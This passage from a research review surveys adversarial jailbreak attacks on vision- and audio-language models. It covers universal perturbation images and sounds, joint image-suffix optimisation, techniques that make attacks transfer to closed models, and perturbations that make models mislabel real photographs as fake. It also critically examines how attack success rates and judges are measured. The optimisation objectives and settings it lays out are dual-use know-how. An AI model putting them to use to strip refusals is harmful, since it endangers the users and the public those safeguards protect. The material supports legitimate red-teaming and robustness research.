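|---|---|---|
| Agreement stage only | 83% | 92% |
| Harmful sentences first, then agreement | 89% | 96% |

The overall gain of 13 points is probably real. With only 100 requests, though, chance could account for the gap between 92% and 96%.

A suffix might help simply because it gives the attacker more to adjust. To test this, Wang, Ji and colleagues replaced the suffix with a second image, which takes up 32 tokens instead of 20. On requests for disinformation, the two-image attack succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the image and suffix. The model tended to agree twice, or to agree and then stop. The researchers suspect that two images pushing for agreement outweigh the request, and that a model trained on single images handles two poorly.

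Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, alternate between updating the image for several steps with the suffix fixed and updating the suffix with the image fixed. They also measure gradients at several random points near the current image and use them to correct the image update, which favours perturbations that still work when the pixels change slightly.

Jointly optimising an image and a 10-token suffix on 25 training requests gave attack success rates of 80% on LLaVA-7B and 85% on MiniGPT-v2, as judged by GPT-4. A 20-token GCG suffix with no adversarial image reached 75% and 77%, while Qi and colleagues' image attack with no suffix reached 46% and 66%. Text alone was therefore stronger than images alone in these tests, but it was weaker in the experiments by Wang, Ji and colleagues, where GCG alone reached 50%. The two studies used different models and GCG settings, so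 we can't tell from their results which channel matters more. Joint optimisation is of little use to an attacker who plants an image for another person's model to read, unless the attacker can also plant text.

### Universal attacks on audio models

Audio-language models take speech or other sound as input. Like an image, a sound file is a long list of numbers that an attacker can adjust in small steps, so much of the method carries over. The literature on audio is far smaller. Of the 65 works Jain and colleagues tabulate, 9 involve audio.

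In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) applied Qi and colleagues' method to SALMONN-7B, using the same 66 sentences and an empty text prompt. They tested the resulting recordings on harmful prompts that the model normally refuses. The success rate reached 65% on the kind of hateful content in the sentences, and the recordings also worked on other kinds of harm.

They then asked for a second sort of universality, across recordings. They optimised a one-second burst of noise p that goes in front of a recording x, averaging the loss over a set B of recordings:

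minimise over p:  (1/|B|) · Σ_{x in B} J(p ‖ x)

The burst worked on an average of 28.3% of prompts when it was trained on four recordings and played before a fifth. It worked on 40% when it was trained on all five and played with no recording after it. Unoptimised random noise worked on 8%, so part of the effect may come from noise confusing the model.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, consider an attacker who plays a sound just after somebody else has finished speaking to a voice assistant. The attacker doesn't know what the person will say. Let u₁ to u_K be spoken questions, c a carrier clip such as music, and a the target reply:

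minimise over δ:  (1/K) · [ J(u₁ ‖ c + δ; a) + … + J(u_K ‖ c + δ; a) ]

At each step, the attacker draws five questions from a larger set and inserts a random delay of up to a tenth of a second before the clip. If the sound has to travel through the air, the attacker also simulates the echoes of five randomly chosen rooms. The attacker cannot control the question, the timing or the room, so the method in effect averages over them. As a result, a universal perturbation needed 10,000 iterations, compared with 500 for a single prompt.

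By their count, the universal attack in this setting succeeded at least 76% of the time. It aimed to make the assistant rudely refuse ordinary questions, which sabotages the assistant but does not extract harmful content from it. In a separate setting, the attacker speaks the harmful request and the perturbation is added to the speech. The request must stay intelligible, so Chen and colleagues limit the perturbation to 2% of the largest possible sound value.

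*GRM* (2026) deals with the same tension by choosing which frequency bands to perturb. For each band, it divides the gradient of the jailbreak loss by the gradient of the speech-recognition loss. It then confines a universal perturbation to the bands with the highest ratios, where a change helps the jailbreak most relative to the damage it does to speech recognition.

### How many training prompts an attack needs

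Rando and colleagues trained universal attacks on 1, 10 and 20 requests and tested each on 80 others:

| Attack | 1 request | 10 requests | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 27.5% | 53.8% | 51.3% |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 31.3% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| GCG text | 17.5% | 50.0% | 46.3% |

An image optimised for one request also worked on more than a quarter of the others, compared with a 2.5% success rate without an attack. Optimising for ten requests raised the rate to 53.8%. Optimising for twenty brought no further measurable gain, since the rate of 51.3% was only two requests lower out of 80.

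The plateau at ten comes from one model and one set of requests, and it may depend on how varied those requests are. Other teams used somewhat larger sets without testing whether they needed them, as far as their set-ups reveal:

| Attack | Text during optimisation | Target | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | None | Harmful sentences | 66 sentences |
| Rahmatullaev and colleagues | One random question per step | One or several phrases of agreement | 150 questions |
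| Wang, Ji and colleagues, second stage | Request and suffix | Agreement that restates the request | 66 requests |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Request and suffix | A harmful response to each request | 25 requests |

All of these are far smaller than the set of 10,000 photographs used in the classifier experiments. One likely reason is that many requests trigger the same refusal behaviour, whereas a classifier has a separate boundary around each of its 1,000 labels.

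### Why a narrow objective gives a broad jailbreak

An adversarial image tuned on 66 insults can also get a model to give advice on crime, though it is not obvious why. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. Prompt tuning can have effects comparable to retraining the model, and a few examples can be enough. On this view, the adversarial image is a tuned prompt, and the 66 insults are examples of a "jailbroken mode" that the model then applies to other subjects.

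This idea motivated the attack. The attack does not test it, though some later results fit it. Gupta and colleagues found that a burst of noise trained on several recordings drew toxic replies to 14 of 24 harmless prompts, as one would expect if the sound had put the model into a hostile mode. Their jailbreak recordings generally did not impair the model's answers to 20 simple reasoning questions, so the recordings had not merely broken the model.

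SALMONN contains a speech encoder whose output can be transcribed, so Gupta and colleagues could examine how the model processed the noise. As the optimisation went on, many of the transcripts turned into hostile first-person statements. These seem to act as a hidden persona, but they can only partly explain why the attack works. When the researchers restricted the perturbation to keep it inconspicuous, the transcripts stayed accurate and harmless, yet the recordings still worked on 7% to 40% of prompts.

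A second explanation is the pull of an affirmative opening, since a model tends to carry on as its reply began. Rahmatullaev and colleagues provide a fairly direct test, because they also placed the phrase at the start of the model's reply themselves, without any adversarial image:

| Model | No attack | Phrase inserted, no image | Image, one phrase | Image, varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
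| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 40.1% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9% | 14.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 16.0% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 45.3% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

The phrase alone raised the rate of unsafe answers on every model, so an affirmative opening does make them more likely. On Llama and Qwen, however, the image was three times as effective as the phrase it was trained to produce, and must have had some other effect too. On Phi it was only half as effective as the phrase. The affirmative opening also cannot explain why Qi and colleagues' image worked, since that image was trained on insults rather than agreements. Wang, Ji and colleagues got their best results by training on both kinds of target, which suggests that the two effects are at least partly separate.

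The third explanation is that the image may suppress refusal inside the model. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in language models depends largely on one direction in the space of internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Subtracting that direction stops the model from refusing, whatever the request. If an image could shift the activations in the same way, it should work on any prompt.

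The evidence for this is indirect. Rando and colleagues used the subtraction as a baseline for comparison with their images. The direction had a success rate of 5.0% when estimated from one request, 73.8% from 10, and 81.3% from 20, the last slightly above the rate for their best image. The images showed a similar jump between 1 and 10 requests, which would be expected if both methods had to average out the details of individual requests to find what the requests share. They also found that a defence that alters internal representations blocked most of the image attacks despite being trained only on text attacks, so the two kinds of attack may act on some of the same internal states.

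However, the method for finding the refusal direction failed when Rando and colleagues applied it to image inputs. An image and the subtraction could also have matching success rates but work in different ways. To test this directly, researchers could record the activations for many requests with and without a universal image, and measure how far the image moves them along the refusal direction. They could then push the activations back and see whether the refusals return.

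## What the reported success rates count

We can learn little from a success rate of 80% unless we know how often the same model complied without the attack and who decided which answers counted as successes. Published white-box results differ widely on both points.

### Early results on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories. They gave each instruction to MiniGPT-4 together with an image, sampled 10 answers, and read the answers themselves to check whether they contained the harmful content. The first row of the table is for an ordinary, unperturbed picture.

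| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or violence when given an ordinary picture. The percentages fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions across the categories. On that split, the overall rate was about 40% for the ordinary picture, 67% for the attack limited to 16/255 and 82% for the attack with no limit, so the strongest attack roughly doubled an already high rate. The last column would then cover only three instructions, and its odd fall from 73.3% to 53.3% at the larger budget would be a difference of six answers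 out of 30.

These figures are averages over all the answers. Some studies instead count a request as broken if any one of several answers is harmful, which gives much higher numbers. If every identity-attack instruction had the same 26.2% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, 95% of the instructions would produce at least one in 10 tries, even if nobody attacked the model.

Qi and colleagues also ran an automated test on 1,225 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark that tend to provoke offensive continuations. The table gives the share of outputs that a classifier marked as toxic in at least one way. The attacked column shows results for the strongest image they made for each model.

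| Model | Ordinary image | Attacked | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 67.2% | 32.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% | 27.1 |
| LLaVA, built on Llama 2 | 9.2% | 52.3% | 43.1 |

LLaVA has the lowest success rate under attack but the largest increase over its rate without the attack. Its language model had the most safety training of the three, and the attack undid more of that training than it did in the other two. How robust the models appear relative to each other therefore depends on whether one compares the rates under attack or the increases.

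### Higher rates from lower baselines

Later experiments by Rahmatullaev and colleagues used models that refused more reliably. With no attack, three of their four models gave unsafe answers to under 4% of the requests in SafeBench, a safety benchmark. Varied openings achieved success rates of 65.0% to 93.4% on those three models, so nearly all of that success came from the attack.

*VisInject* cites the success rate of Rahmatullaev and colleagues' attack as "up to 81%", the figure in their abstract, but their results for individual models go up to 93.4%. Two different benchmarks are also called "SafeBench". Cui and colleagues use a set of 500 requests published with FigStep, an earlier attack, while Rahmatullaev and colleagues cite a separate framework by Ying and colleagues. Success rates on the two are not comparable.

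### Whether the perturbations are imperceptible

Rahmatullaev and colleagues apparently use budgets from 13/255, slightly below the common 16/255, to 64/255, four times that.

Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, measured how much such budgets damage a picture. They used structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. PGD images scored 0.598 at 16/255, 0.313 at 32/255 and 0.131 at 64/255. Their own attack adds the average squared change to the loss instead of setting a hard limit on each pixel. Its images scored 0.474, worse than PGD at 16/255, yet Mia and Amini describe the result as imperceptible. An article from their university, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), goes further and calls the changes "microscopic".

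Even a perturbation limit of 16/255 may be visible. The photos in *VisInject* use that limit, and their reported signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 14 out of 255 in each pixel value. The paper calls one of these photos perceptually indistinguishable from the original, but GPT-4o's response to the same photo mentioned distortion in the image.

The visibility of a perturbation matters mainly when an attacker plants the image where a victim will see it. In that case, a success rate obtained with a limit of 64/255, or with no limit, does not show how well faint perturbations work.

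### What to compare the attack with

Whether a model answers a harmful question depends on the picture that comes with it, even when nobody has optimised the picture. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) paired harmful questions with ordinary photographs. When the photograph had nothing to do with the question, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to about 5.1% of questions about illegal activity and 2.3% of those about hate speech. Photographs that matched the question raised these rates considerably. The success rate of an attack that starts from a photograph should therefore be compared with the rate for the unaltered photograph.

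When Qi and colleagues put no limit on changes to the image, they started the attack from random noise but compared its results with those of an ordinary picture. Unoptimised noise would have been a better control, since strange inputs alone can disrupt refusals. In Gupta and colleagues' audio experiments, plain noise worked on 8% of prompts.

Comparisons between attacks have a similar weakness. Mia and Amini reran PGD on MiniGPT-4 with a perturbation budget of 64/255 and found toxic outputs in 54.2% of cases. Qi and colleagues had reported 67.2% for the same model, budget and classifier. JaiLIP's 66.4% is 12 points above the rerun but slightly below the original result. The prompts or settings may have differed, but much of JaiLIP's apparent advantage could come from a weak rerun of PGD.

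### Who decides that an attack worked

Reading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so most studies use software to score them. The toxicity figures above come from Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 on six attributes such as threats and profanity. Qi and colleagues counted an attribute as present when its score was above 0.5. They also ran the same outputs through a second classifier, Detoxify. For the 64/255 image, Perspective API marked 12.2% of MiniGPT-4's outputs as severely toxic, while Detoxify marked 5.4%. Both rates were much higher than for the ordinary picture, so the increase is more certain than its size.

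In these tests the classifiers score only the output, not the request. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model writes abuse, but it is a poor way to detect jailbreaks. When Wang, Ji and colleagues asked an attacked model for a computer virus, it wrote a rant about humanity instead. A toxicity classifier could well count that rant as a successful attack, and it might score calm, accurate instructions for a crime as harmless.

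A language model can judge replies against a more detailed rubric. Mia and Amini trained an image on 130 harmful answers about transport, asked 150 questions on the subject, and had GPT-5 score each reply from 1 to 5. They counted replies that scored 4 or 5 as jailbroken. The share of jailbroken replies rose from 30.0% to 75.3% on BLIP-2 and from 46.7% to 84.7% on MiniGPT-4.

The paper's printed example shows how much a success rate can leave out. The researchers asked BLIP-2 how to roll through stop signs without being caught on camera. With the clean image, the model did not refuse but repeated the request. With the adversarial image, it wrote a list of steps, including one to come to a complete stop. The attack clearly changed the model's behaviour, but part of the change was that the model answered at all, and its answer was not much use to someone trying to break the law.

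*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several automated judges with human majority votes on 596 model outputs. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that people consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful outputs but flagged too many harmless ones. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

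The effect on a reported success rate follows from

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

If half of a set of outputs were truly harmful and these error rates still applied, the classifier would label 58% of them harmful. The chat model with the highest recall would label between 35% and 40% harmful, and the one with the lowest recall 3% or 4%. Precision usually falls when harmful outputs are rare, so a judge that is adequate for measuring a strong attack can be misleading for a baseline of 2%.

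Errors accumulate when a study samples many answers and stops at the first one the judge flags. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in tests of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variants of a request until one seems to work. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. Collecting several flagged answers for each request made the results more reliable.

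### A changed answer and a delivered message

So far, success has meant that the model produced harmful content. An attacker who plants an image for someone else's model usually wants something more specific, such as a particular web address in the reply. *VisInject* calls success at this "injection" and measures it separately from whether the reply changed at all, which can be called "disruption".

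The experiment used seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. For each phrase, the researchers optimised a universal image on two, three or four small open models. They then used a second network to turn each universal image into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary pictures, including photographs, screenshots and documents. They asked the models 15 harmless questions about each picture, with and without the noise. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

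A simple program compared the wording within each pair and counted the answer as disrupted if the similarity was below 0.85. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged how far the meaning had changed and whether the attacker's content had appeared.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed, by the program | 66.4% |
| Meaning changed substantially or completely, by the judge | 46.6% |
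| Any content related to the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| A close variant of the target, or better | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The target itself, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The 66.4% disruption rate combines very different results from different models. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, while the other three models changed theirs in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Without BLIP-2, the disruption rate was 99.5% and the rate of injection in the broadest sense was 1.1%.

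Both measures also count weak effects as successes. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the program counted every answer as disrupted, but the judge found a substantial change of meaning in only 56.2% of them. Most of the rest had just been reworded. The test compared each noisy picture with a clean one, so it doesn't separate the attack's effect from that of any noise of the same strength. Of the 50 injections, 31 were fragments on a related theme. In one, the model described a photograph as a collage of text that included the word "President", and this counted towards the election target.

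Both word-for-word injections came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the case the paper describes, the model was asked to extract all the text from a screenshot of code, but it described the screenshot as a web browser and gave the attacker's address. On a scanned bill, another model invented fields for an account number and a bank when the attacker's target text was a request for a card number. The attacker's message apparently enters the output most easily when similar text would already be likely there.

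The judge's reliability is less certain than the paper's wording implies. The paper reports the judge's agreement with a "human labeller", but the labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models' agreement was 0.77 for injection and 0.64 for disruption. The injection sample had to include ten hand-picked cases, because 100 ordinary pairs would have contained about one.

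### What VisInject leaves open

*VisInject* argues that the success rates of 60% to 80% in earlier work confuse disruption with injection. The distinction is useful, but the paper's low injection rate comes from one particular procedure. The second network in that procedure, AnyAttack, reduces the universal image to 768 numbers and generates noise from them. Its developers trained it to imitate the content of images, not to preserve a sentence. *VisInject* gives the AnyAttack step as a likely reason why the exact words are lost.

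Images optimised directly against a model can make it produce exact words. Carlini and colleagues made every model they tested produce a chosen phrase in every case, using a new image each time. *VisInject* also cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which adversarial images controlled LLaVA's output at least 80% of the time. An attacker with the weights can optimise images directly instead of using AnyAttack, so the 0.030% injection rate does not represent white-box attacks in general.

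The experiment also did not test jailbreaks. All the questions were harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse. A universal image can be bad at getting a particular sentence into the answer and still be good at removing refusals, which is easier because many different answers count as compliance. Qi and colleagues read the answers for harmful content, so a reply that was only garbled would not have counted as a success. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that count any changed answer as a success.

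### Why BLIP-2 did not react

In *VisInject*, BLIP-2's answers did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs, even though it was one of the models used to optimise the universal images. BLIP-2 uses a component called a Q-Former to compress each image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. The paper suggests that this compression filters out the perturbation and might serve as a defence that needs little extra computation.

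Mia and Amini's results at Florida International University make that hard to believe. They optimised the image directly through the Q-Former in a version of BLIP-2. Ordinary PGD at 16/255, the same budget as in *VisInject*, raised the share of toxic outputs from 33.7% to 62.8%, and JaiLIP reached 69.2%. Qi and colleagues had already jailbroken MiniGPT-4, which also has a Q-Former, in 2023.

The two BLIP-2 experiments differ in several ways that could account for the conflict. *VisInject* used a smaller language model, OPT-2.7B instead of Vicuna-13B. It lists three possible causes of its own:

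- AnyAttack may have removed whatever part of the signal affected BLIP-2.
- The pictures were shrunk from 448 to 224 pixels a side before BLIP-2 processed them, which smooths out fine noise, and the Q-Former then compressed them further.
- During the joint optimisation, BLIP-2's gradients may have been too small to compete with those of the other models.

Mia and Amini's attack avoided AnyAttack, the resizing and the joint optimisation, so we cannot tell from its success which of them mattered. The attack does show that a Q-Former alone is not enough to stop an attacker who has the weights. *VisInject* proposes giving the original universal image directly to BLIP-2, which would narrow down the causes. A score of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test, or from a model that barely used the picture when answering these questions. The response pairs are public, so other researchers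 can check.

### Results on more recent open models

MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2 and the first LLaVA all date from 2023, and their weak refusals are a poor guide to current models. Much of the later white-box work measures how much an attack disrupts a model's answers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran PGD with no target answer against LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured how often the models still answered questions about photographs correctly. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

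Rahmatullaev and colleagues' jailbreaks worked less often on Llama-3.2-Vision than on a smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, which puts the two families in the same order. That may be a coincidence, because whether a model reads a photograph correctly doesn't determine whether it refuses harmful requests.

For newer models, dividing answers only into refusals and successes can mislead in another way. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) sorts answers into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and full compliance. Its attacks hide the request in pictures and do not use gradients, but the same scoring would work for optimised images. In one test, Qwen3-VL-235B refused in 1.6% of cases, misunderstood the request in 64.2%, partly complied in 4.9% and fully complied in 29.2%. Counting every answer other than a refusal as a success would give a success rate of 98.4%,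 more than three times the rate of full compliance.

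## Whether the attacks carry over to models the attacker cannot open

An attacker who can't compute gradients through a closed model can optimise an image on open surrogate models and send it to the closed one. The attack transfers if the image still works there. The first large study of jailbreak images found almost no transfer. Researchers had good reason to expect it, because adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard with text suffixes optimised on open models.

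### Ways to encourage transfer

An image optimised on one surrogate tends to exploit details that other models don't share. The simplest remedy is to add up the losses from several surrogates. With J_M for the loss from model M, the attacker solves

minimise over v:  Σ_M Σₙ J_M(v; qₙ, aₙ)

The hope is that an image that fools all of the surrogates relies on something they have in common with the target.

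Random transformations work on the image instead. At each step the attacker shifts, rotates and rescales the picture at random before computing the gradient, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions gets a high loss. A smoothness penalty discourages fine noise in a similar spirit. The usual one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(v) = Σᵢⱼ √( (v_{i+1,j} − v_{i,j})² + (v_{i,j+1} − v_{i,j})² )

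For a 224-by-224 greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, the penalty is 223 if one half is black and the other white, and about 70,000 if the image is a checkerboard of single pixels. The penalty therefore pushes the optimiser towards broad shapes.

The attacker can also accept a wider range of target answers, for instance by using the meaning-based loss of Cui and colleagues, so that the image depends less on the surrogate's exact phrasing.

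### Forty open models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that differ in encoder, language model or training data, which let them check each factor. The attack used the summed loss above, without random transformations or a smoothness penalty. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the replies were.

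Researchers first optimised images to jailbreak 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, in fewer than 500 steps, and none jailbroke any other model. The images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder or the same language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The researchers then optimised images on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even for new requests, and on no model outside that group.

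Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there are so many possible images that the optimiser can find one that works on all eight models but not on a ninth.

The experiments found transfer only between near-copies of the attacked model. The score for harmful and useful replies was about 87.5% on the attacked model. On three other models that started from identical weights but trained on additional data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Transfer also faded as a model continued training. An image optimised after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with roughly 30% with no attack.

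One small change in training eliminated transfer. Some developers first train the projector alone, with the language model fixed, and then train both together. Others train both together from the start. An image optimised on a model trained in one stage had no effect on an otherwise identical model trained in two. The first stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

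Optimising an attack on eight near-identical models raised the score on a ninth almost to the maximum, except when the ninth was the two-stage model. An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a secret model. A company that deploys a lightly retrained version of an open model may be more exposed, because an attacker can retrain the same open model to make similar versions.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable jailbreak images, and they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate attacks. Rando and colleagues independently found that their attacks did not transfer between versions of Chameleon.

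### Why a jailbreak image may fit only one model

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failure by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation. A network might turn an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and compute the score w · φ(x). A second network that applies the same rotation to φ(x) and w gives the same score for every input, so any change to the input affects both scores equally.

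Now add a vector δ directly to the internal representation. The first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between the two. Suppose δ is the best attack on the first network and Q is random. The ratio of the second effect to the first is then zero on average, with a typical size of

√( 2 / (πH) )

For H = 4,096, this is about 0.012. The effect on the second network is therefore roughly 1% of what was intended, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

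Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that jailbreak images behave like the kind of attack that doesn't transfer, even though pixels are an input. The language model receives only the projector's output, and projectors differ a great deal between models. When the team ran 100 ordinary images through several VLMs, no two models had similar vectors after the projector, but the vectors in the last layer were similar if the models shared a language model. When the team skipped the projector and optimised the vectors that come after it, the attack transferred.

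Their results for text fit the same explanation. A text suffix optimised on two Prismatic models worked up to 100% of the time on some of the other 14 but failed completely on others. Soft prompts, which are optimised vectors inserted directly into a language model, did not transfer between independently developed models, but did transfer among 13 retrained versions of one Llama model, whose internal vectors are nearly parallel.

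The rotation is only a toy model, since real networks differ in many other ways. The experiments also cover only VLMs with a separate encoder. Still, the account explains why sharing an encoder didn't help in the 2024 study. Two models can extract identical features from an image and still pass very different vectors to their language models.

### A universal jailbreak from a single surrogate

Cui and colleagues combined random transformations, total variation and meaning-based targets in an attack called UltraBreak. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on five other open models. The image raised the average success rate on those five from 6.0% to 52.2% on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and from 40.6% to 71.1% on SafeBench. On AdvBench, the images of Qi and colleagues and of Wang, Ji and colleagues, rebuilt on Qwen2-VL-7B, did no better on average than using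 no attack.

UltraBreak also adds fixed wording to each request that tells the model how to begin its answer, so some of the effect could come from the text. Cui and colleagues tested versions with parts removed. These are the AdvBench results, with LLaVA-1.6 kept apart from the other targets:

| Version | Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | LLaVA-1.6 | Average of Qwen-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|
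| Wording only, no image | 10.2% | 91.2% | 4.3% |
| No transformations or smoothness penalty | 63.3% | 80.0% | 13.1% |
| Exact words as the target | 57.7% | 88.9% | 23.9% |
| Full attack | 72.7% | 92.9% | 45.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, so counting that model as a success for the image would be misleading. On the other three models, the image clearly matters. The attack in the row without transformations or smoothing is the closest to the one in the 2024 study, and it too works well on the surrogate but transfers little. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, although UltraBreak's open targets don't include any Prismatic models.

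With the transformations and the penalty, the optimised image developed shapes resembling letters instead of looking like noise. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because VLMs of all kinds learn to read text in pictures. The results for FigStep, which prints the request in an image and needs no gradients, support this. FigStep averaged 66.5% on the same five models on SafeBench, close to UltraBreak's 71.1%, but it needs a new image for each request.

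The effect was much smaller on closed models. UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude-3-haiku. These are small, inexpensive models, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, so the rise on Claude would be from three successes to eight. The average rise, from 20% to 32%, is probably more than chance, but the gains on individual models may not be. The tests without an image covered only open models, so the wording of the prompts may account for part of the gain on closed models too.

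### Jailbreak Connectivity

The best results on newer closed models come from an attacker who learns from the target's replies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, start with two different images, x₁ and x₂, that both jailbreak an open model. They then look for a curve of working images between them:

φ(u) = (1 − u)² x₁ + 2u(1 − u) x_c + u² x₂,  0 ≤ u ≤ 1

The optimisation changes only the control image x_c to lower the average loss over random points on the curve. All 21 images sampled from the finished curve jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight line between the same endpoints. Successful jailbreaks thus seem to form connected regions, which give the attacker many images to choose from.

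To choose images that will transfer, the method trains two small classifiers for each target model. One predicts whether the target will answer instead of refusing, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. Their training labels come from the target's responses to earlier jailbreak images. The attacker never sees the target's weights but must query the target beforehand, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than UltraBreak.

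The classifiers account for much of the method's success. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, the full method succeeded on 70.0% of requests to InternVL3.5-8B. Without the refusal classifier, the figure fell to 39.3%, and without the other classifier, it fell to 54.9%. But FORCE, an earlier attack designed to make the image depend less on features specific to the surrogate, reached 66.1% in the same test. Some jailbreak images evidently transfer between current open models when the attacker makes them for a particular request.

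Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. The comparison doesn't include bare requests on those two models, but bare requests succeeded about 5% of the time on the open models in the study.

The images sent to the closed models were not universal. To make a universal image, the team returned to the approach of Qi and colleagues, using 100 harmful sentences as targets and no text prompt. They tested this image only on open models, where it worked for 34 of 40 new requests on the surrogate and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5-8B.

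*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a higher rate of 68.9% on Gemini, a commercial service. This is 3.6 points above the next-best attack. A GPT model judged the answers, and the paper warns against treating that model's verdicts as equal to human labels.

### Changing what a closed model sees

A different family of attacks leaves refusals alone and makes the model misperceive the picture. It extends the encoder-only attack of Zini and colleagues to several public encoders f₁ to f_K at once, and limits the change to the source image:

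maximise over v:  Σₖ cos( fₖ(v), fₖ(v_target) ),  with every |vⱼ − v_source,j| ≤ ε

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, carried attacks over to models they could not open by using ordinary PGD on public CLIP models, mostly at ε = 8/255. They used no new techniques because they wanted to find out how little an attacker needs.

In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that their features matched the words "fake news", then asked six models whether the photographs were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in all of them. In another test, with 90 pairings of ten public figures, hiding a person's identity was easier than replacing it with a particular one. Four models failed to recognise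 the person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%.

Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack. For medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255, and even then the models often repeated the medicine's real name in their answers. Each perturbation was made for one source and one target, so none is universal.

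Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, made universal perturbations. "Universal" here has its older meaning from work on classifiers, where a single perturbation works on many photographs. They optimised each perturbation on 20 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make a model describe a chosen target image, then added it to 30 new photographs.

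| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, new photographs | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Per-image attack, photographs it was made for | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| Per-image attack, new photographs | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

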